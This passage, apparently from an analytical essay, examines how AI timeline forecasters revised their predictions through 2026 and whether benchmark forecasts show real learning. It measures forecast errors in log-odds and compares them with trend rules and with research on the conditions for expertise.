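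The forecasters also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had given the question little thought, and some had explicitly made no such allowance. The old and new dates may therefore not be perfectly comparable. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to grade, because if a milestone arrives late, graders will have to decide whether a slowdown caused the delay.

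### Whether the later dates were an overcorrection

One can roughly check the size of the 2025 revisions against the measured pace of progress. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 3.2 years away. At 65% of the expected pace, those 3.2 years become 5, which gives spring 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030. The same calculation for Lifland gives late 2034, very close to the new median of January 2035.

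By this calculation the revisions were about the right size, but the calculation is generous to them. AGI arrives during 2027 in the scenario, and both forecasters' medians were already later than that, especially Lifland's. Someone whose median was 2031 should not have been very surprised to see events fall behind the scenario. A slow start was still some evidence for later dates, because a median can be later than the most likely year simply by allowing for obstacles that appear late. But it was probably not enough to justify moving Lifland's median by four years. Lifland and Kokotajlo noticed something similar in February 2026. The measured pace, adjusted for an expected slowdown in computing power, implied full coding automation in mid-2028, which was earlier than either of their medians.

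The authors had other reasons for caution in 2025, including the errors in the old model and the evidence about programmers, so moving to later dates was reasonable given what they knew. But the move looks somewhat too large, and they reversed much of it within months.

The order of the revisions suggests a different fault, which is that each step was too small. Kokotajlo moved the AGI date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, then in April and again in August 2026 moved the date for an automated coder earlier. A forecaster who overreacted to each piece of news would tend to reverse direction more often. A median moves later as time passes even without news, but Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by about two and a half years in the nine months after April 2025, which is too much for the passage of time alone to explain. There are too few revisions to test this properly.

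Many other forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the scenario's research and expected slower progress, took this as weak evidence that his company's forecasts had been better. The evidence was very weak because no milestone had been reached or missed. The other forecasters had only changed their opinions, and a year later many opinions had changed again.

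### The return to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

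The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

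Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group estimated that AI's acceleration of AI research was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Their late-2025 model had moved their dates later partly because it assumed a weaker speed-up, an assumption that now looks mistaken.

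The size of the mistake depends on an uncertain measurement. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less unlikely under the group's model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted version either, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

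Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One used Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high, and another used an Anthropic graph of the share of its research that AI had automated. The results agree fairly well, but they rely on overlapping evidence from one company over a few months. When the group kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's figure for November, the median was February 2027, and also requiring a speed-up of just 1.2 in May made it later. They warned that they had written quickly, might have made modelling errors and had reached no strong conclusion about why the August model had failed.

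In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also thought that many forecasters should have updated months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration. Both criticisms could be right, since a forecaster can ignore weak evidence for months and then overreact to a single report. The outcome in 2027 will show whether the group has done so, unless a slowdown intervenes.

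### Errors that forecasters found in their own reasoning

Benjamin Todd's review identifies two errors that other forecasters can avoid. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

Hedging in this way can be reasonable when the two trends seem equally likely, because a central estimate between them limits the error whichever one continues, as long as the forecaster's range includes both. It becomes a mistake when the forecaster still gives the slow trend the same weight after a year of results closer to the fast one. Todd also thought the forecasts had given too little weight to further acceleration.

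Todd's second error was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. Adding another 10 points gives a forecast of 30% for the next year, while doubling the score again gives 40%. Doubling can't continue beyond 100%, so a better method is to extrapolate the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and multiplying them by 2.25 again gives a score of 36%. This method predicts larger gains in the middle of the range and smaller ones near the top.

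After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score passed that level in 2025. Todd also forecast 97% for 2030, which implies that most of the gain would come after 2026. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These forecasts were more aggressive than most panellists' on the benchmarks, but still much too low.

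Todd reports correcting both errors by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since, but the evidence for the improvement is thin. Late in 2025, Todd still forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score of only 23% for the end of 2026, and AI had far exceeded that by the end of 2025. Todd's later forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon looked good in October 2026, but its deadline hadn't passed. Todd also forecast that leading AI companies would earn $225bn a year by the end of 2026, and thought this might be too high. If so, it would be a rare case of Todd overestimating progress, though the result could still fall within the stated range.

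A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a different error in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The forecaster had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times longer, and the forecaster thought well over 100 times was plausible. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster can therefore predict the METR figure correctly and still badly misjudge what AI can do on other kinds of work.

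### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

This distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to check was central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

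Patel had watched AI go from struggling with school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. AI was still weak at asking deep new questions, but he argued that this would matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that improve their models, even if nobody can explain them, and persistent trial and error can find such methods. Patel also cited METR's report and Anthropic's figures showing that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

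Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself many times over without much more computing power or new data from the real world. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely.

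Neither Patel's change of mind nor Erdil's caution has been scored yet, and whether an explosion happens won't be enough to show who is the better forecaster. If Kokotajlo's probability is 50%, an explosion before 2029 would favor his forecast over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, and no explosion by then would favor Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Erdil also made predictions that can be checked sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

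### Choosing the questions and marking the answers

People's memories of their own forecasts are less reliable than a written record. Carlini (2024) introduced a public forecasting survey in *You should forecast the future of AI*, pointing out that people easily forget both what they once thought impossible and what they thought AI would soon solve but hasn't. Many people he spoke to were very confident about AI's future, and he thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier.

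Forecasters who keep a written record can still choose which predictions to make. *2025 in AI predictions* graded various people's public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's capabilities, the opposite of Todd's conclusion about the following months. Its author noted that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Someone who expects little to happen has less to announce, so a collection of bold public predictions will contain more overestimates than a survey that asks everyone the same questions.

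The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has chosen and graded its own predictions since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Score, counting partial hits as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 58% |
| 2022–2025 | 17 | 10 | 12 | 56% |

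The score barely changed, and the latest set was among the worst, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The later predictions may have been harder, so this doesn't show that the forecasters failed to learn. The report gives no probabilities, so a miss on an unlikely prediction counts as much as a miss on a near certainty. Many of the predictions are about investment, regulation or the chip industry rather than AI's abilities.

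The grading is sometimes lenient. In 2021 the report predicted that a smaller model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% against the record of 90.88%. But that model had about a fifth as many parameters as the record holder, so it met neither condition. The report also gave half credit for its prediction that an AI media company would be investigated over election misuse, with the explanation that this had not happened yet.

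The AI Futures Project's grading is stricter and easier to check, since the project published a spreadsheet and disclosed errors that made it look worse. But selection affects even this record. *AI 2027* drew on what it described as previous forecasting successes, which also gave readers a reason to pay attention. When many people forecast AI, some will do well for a while by luck, and they are the ones whose later predictions attract scrutiny. Those who did badly may stop forecasting or never publish a review, so the surviving records probably make self-grading forecasters look more accurate than they are as a group.

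One of the *State of AI Report*'s nine open predictions for 2027 reads only "AGI 2027". It includes no definition or probability, so its result will depend heavily on who grades it.

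## Whether the changes show learning

A hit rate, a pace multiplier and an error in percentage points measure different things and cannot be converted into one another. Benchmark forecasts are easier to compare across rounds because several groups have predicted percentage scores up to about a year ahead, so their errors are on the same scale.

### One scale for the errors

Percentage points are a poor unit for this, since someone who forecasts 92% can't underestimate the result by more than 8 points. Log-odds remove that limit. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

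ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, since it halves the share of problems that the AI still gets wrong.

Call the result's log-odds minus the forecast's the shortfall. It is positive when forecasters underestimated progress, which reverses the sign used for errors in percentage points. For MATH in June 2022 the shortfall is

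ln(0.503/0.497) − ln(0.127/0.873) = 0.01 + 1.93 = 1.94,

meaning that the odds of solving a problem were about seven times what the crowd expected.

| Round | Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
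| | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +0.25 |
| | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.88 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
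| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | +0.42 |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least +1.11 |

The average shortfall was 0.58 in the 2021 round, 0.56 in the 2022 round and 0.27 in the AI Digest survey. Most of this apparent reduction in bias comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which survey respondents overestimated. Without it, their average shortfall was 0.54, about the same as in the earlier rounds. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, fell less, from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.54.

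The early figures are just as sensitive to a single question. Without MATH, the average miss in the 2021 round was 0.25, smaller than in any later round. Dropping one question can therefore make forecasters appear to have improved or to have got worse.

LEAP's experts forecast later than the others and did no better. If Todd is right that the best LiveCodeBench Pro score reached 53% by the end of 2025, the experts' shortfall on that test was 1.94, as large as the well-known miss on MATH. But that question was still open in early December 2026, and large underestimates become apparent sooner than small ones.

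### Different people, different lead times

Hypermind's contestants and the AI Digest's readers were very different groups, and accuracy can vary widely between forecasters even on the same questions. In summer 2022, Steinhardt and Hypermind's crowd answered the same two questions within a month of each other. Steinhardt's average miss was 0.25 and the crowd's was 0.56. That gap of 0.31 is more than twice the 0.13 drop in the average miss between the 2021 round and the AI Digest survey. The change of participants could therefore explain the whole improvement or hide a larger one.

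AI Digest respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3 had a median forecast of about 50% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in early 2025, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. Their shortfall of −1.03 means they overestimated FrontierMath by as much as the AI Digest respondents underestimated Cybench.

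The Metaculus question also shows how much an error can shrink as the deadline approaches. A later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, an error of only −0.07. Comparing a January forecast from one year with an autumn forecast from another would therefore show a large improvement unrelated to forecasting skill.

Lead time doesn't explain the differences between the main rounds, however. Hypermind's forecasters were predicting nine to eleven months ahead in both years. The later AI Digest respondents had a slightly harder task, predicting eleven to thirteen months ahead, but missed by a little less. LEAP's experts had the shortest lead time, which should have made forecasting easier, but they did worse on FrontierMath.

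### News during the survey

The AI Digest survey's near-perfect FrontierMath forecast depended on the announcement of o3. Before the announcement, the median forecast was near 10%, a shortfall of about 1.8. Two and a half years after Minerva, people who cared enough about AI progress to take a survey on it were about to repeat the MATH miss almost exactly. Using the earlier median and keeping the other three benchmarks unchanged raises the survey's average miss from 0.54 to about 1.0, which is worse than in 2021.

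That is a little unfair to the respondents, because the announcement probably raised their SWE-bench forecasts too, and an earlier, lower median might have been closer to the result. Good forecasters also change their forecasts when they see new evidence. But Hypermind's 2021 crowd had no such evidence, because the news about Minerva came nine months after their round closed.

### Ceilings and faulty tests

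Benchmarks tend to reach their maximum within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and errors in percentage points must shrink as scores approach 100%. This has affected the comparison only slightly. Between the 2021 round and the AI Digest survey, the average miss fell by a quarter in percentage points (from 13.5 to 10.1) and by a fifth in log-odds.

Log-odds also have a weakness, because they treat 100% as the highest achievable score. If 5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty and unsolvable, the real maximum is 95%, and measuring against it changes the shortfall from −0.55 to −0.78. If 10% are faulty, the shortfall is −1.60. Both error rates are within the range that Epoch AI considered likely. The survey's one clear overestimate could therefore be moderate or very large, depending on how many problems are faulty, which nobody has established.

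RE-Bench has the reverse problem, since an AI can score above the expert level of 1. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible average across the benchmark's seven tasks is 1.82, and noticed that some respondents had forecast more than that, apparently without considering the limit. If 1.82 counts as 100%, the median forecast fell short by just 0.07, and including it lowers the survey's average miss to 0.45, the most favourable figure one can reasonably give for 2025.

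The results can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may have lowered AI systems' scores in 2025. If so, a forecast that looked perfect was slightly too low.

### Progress that sped up

A forecaster can also improve and still make larger errors if AI progress speeds up, and there is good evidence that it did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster that October. In a newer Epoch AI estimate, the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

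When progress speeds up, a forecaster's error can grow even if they foresee a larger share of the gain. Suppose a forecaster foresees half of a year's gain when progress runs at 6 points a year, and so misses by 3 points. Two years later they foresee 70% of the gain, but progress now runs at 14 points a year, so they miss by 4.2 points.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a speed-up and found strong evidence of one in the index, the time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This coding test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not concentrated on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a change reliably. Epoch AI warned that the other three measures cover mainly programming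 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Most of the benchmarks that people forecast are of this kind. Forecasters may have been more accurate about other abilities, but hardly anyone scored those forecasts.

The speed-up excuses some errors better than others. It came too late to affect the 2021 and 2022 rounds. In early 2025 it was only months old, and it was reasonable to doubt, as Todd did, that it would last. By spring 2026 METR had measured it repeatedly, yet the LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast still matched the older, slower trend.

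### People against a trend rule

Forecasters can be compared with a mechanical rule, such as extending the past trend in a straight line, applied to the same questions on the same day. The lead time, ceiling and speed-up are then the same for both. A hard year raises both sets of errors, so the ratio between them is a much fairer measure of skill than the errors themselves. The participants still differ between rounds, but the comparison can show whether those in each round improved on the rule's predictions.

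The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. Measured in log-odds, Hypermind's 2021 crowd had 29% less error than this forecast on MATH and MMLU, and its 2022 crowd had 42% less. The AI Digest respondents had about 63% less error across their four percentage benchmarks using corrected starting scores, or 52% less using the FrontierMath median from before o3. This steady gain over the no-change forecast is the best sign of improvement in these figures. LEAP's experts fit this trend on FrontierMath, where they had 61% less error, but not on LiveCodeBench Pro, where they had at most 43% less.

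Still, a forecast that nothing will change is easy to beat. After Minerva, anyone could do so by adding a generous amount to the latest score. That may be all that forecasters learned, and though it was useful, it takes little insight to apply.

Comparing forecasts with a continuation of the recent trend is a harder test, but it requires past scores. MATH had few in 2021, and FrontierMath was only weeks old when the AI Digest survey opened. Only the 2022 round has a ready comparison. Steinhardt's straight-line extrapolation missed by 0.63 on average, slightly worse than Hypermind's crowd at 0.56 and much worse than Steinhardt's own forecast at 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's medians did not beat trend extrapolation, although most of those questions were not about AI. Nobody seems to have published the comparison for the 2025 forecasts.

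Comparing forecasters with a trend also depends on which trend is used. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores available up to some date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated this with later dates. On the three measures that had accelerated, the most accurate was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But someone choosing a rule in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, because none had been released. A fair test would compare the AI Digest respondents with whatever rule looked best in December 2024, most likely a slower line than the one AI followed. A rule chosen later would be based on information the respondents didn't have.

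### How little a few rounds can show

Five benchmark questions in one year sound like five tests of a forecaster, but they are closer to one. If AI companies find a better training method, scores rise on all five benchmarks and every forecast is too low. When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the questions carry about as much information on the average error as

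n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5/3.8, or about 1.3. Adding more questions hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth only 1.4. Three such rounds would amount to about four independent observations.

The 0.7 correlation between errors is an assumption. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same general ability, but forecast errors need not be correlated just because scores are. The 2025 errors went in both directions, so 0.7 may be too high. At 0.3, the five questions would count as 2.3 independent questions.

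The evidence would be weak even with no correlation. The average shortfall fell by 0.31 between the 2021 round and the AI Digest survey, but the errors varied so widely within each round that this difference has a standard error of about 0.6. A drop this large could easily happen without any learning, and real learning could just as easily fail to show up.

### What people need in order to learn

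The scores do not settle whether forecasters have learned, but we can also ask whether AI forecasting is a task that people get better at. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. People develop real skill when their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and when they get long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders have these conditions, because burning buildings give warning signs before they collapse and commanders soon find out who read the signs correctly. People who forecast individual share prices or distant political events have almost nothing to learn from.

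People can learn even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good players reliably find the better bets. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Otherwise, people draw lessons from random variation.

The best evidence on forecasting in particular comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project randomly assigned some forecasters to receive less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. In each of the four years, trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate than untrained ones, as measured by Brier scores.

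Experience alone helped much less. Forecasters had 100 to 150 questions a year and could see their scores and rankings, yet returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers had the same average score. In the third year, the untrained veterans did 9% worse than the untrained newcomers.

Practice at updating forecasts may have helped. People who made more forecasts on each question were more accurate in the first three years, though not in the fourth. Nobody assigned them to update more often, so they may simply have been keener. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), also based on the tournaments, describes the best forecasters as people who treated forecasting as a skill requiring deliberate practice and kept up with events. Mellers et al. (2014) report that teamwork and "tracking", which meant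 grouping the top performers together, both improved calibration.

Gains of this size would be very hard to detect in the AI record. In the second year, training lowered the average Brier score from 0.39 to 0.34 on a scale that runs to 2, equivalent to a drop of 0.025 on the more common scale that runs to 1. If an analyst needs about 200 independent questions a year to detect a change of 0.05 on the more common scale, detecting a change of 0.025 would take about 800. Chang and colleagues needed far fewer because they compared trained and untrained people on the same questions and adjusted each score for the question's difficulty. No AI forecasting round has had a comparison group like this.

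### Whether one-year benchmark forecasts qualify

Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead plausibly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Progress has been surprisingly regular. The leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index have followed a straight line since September 2024, and the log of METR's time horizon rose fairly steadily for years before that. The outcome is usually a published number, so a forecaster can't explain away a miss as easily as a political pundit can. Feedback also arrives well before the deadline, because companies release new models every few weeks and each release shows whether the forecast is on course. A person who revised a dozen benchmark forecasts after every release would get a lot of the focused practice that was associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

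Most people who forecast AI answer five or ten questions once a year, and many take part only once, whereas forecasters in the tournaments answered more than a hundred. The benchmarks also change. Someone who learned how MATH scores behave had little time to use that knowledge before MATH was nearly solved, and scores on FrontierMath reached 94% within two years of its release.

The feedback can also be ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LiveCodeBench Pro results pointed out that the four best models at the time had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, but together they had solved three. The starting score was therefore 7% for any one of these models and 20% for the four combined. By the combined count, the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was below what AI had already achieved.

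Forecasters can draw the wrong lesson even from clear feedback. In May 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI wrote that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% a reasonable forecast. The researcher reasoned that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so an AI that could handle most graduate mathematics ought to score near 75%. The result was 40.7%. The researcher then concluded that these levels were a poor guide to what AI can solve, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument, and that their own update on o3 had been too large. Both conclusions were reasonable, but anyone who became more cautious as a result would have been surprised when the score rose to 94% over the next nine months, a bigger jump in log-odds than Minerva's.

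Forecasters seem to have corrected a large mistake they all shared, but they don't seem to have become more skilled. Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3%. An error that large is clear without a hundred questions, and they largely corrected it within a year. Meanwhile, the amount by which they underestimated MMLU scores doubled.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, can be excellent at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman was especially interested in people who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, become confident, and carry that confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. The AI Digest respondents' intervals were well calibrated on benchmarks but much less reliable on revenue,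 even though both forecasts had the same deadline. Questions about when AI will match human experts at everything differ from the benchmark questions much more than the revenue questions do, and forecasters get no score on them until it happens.
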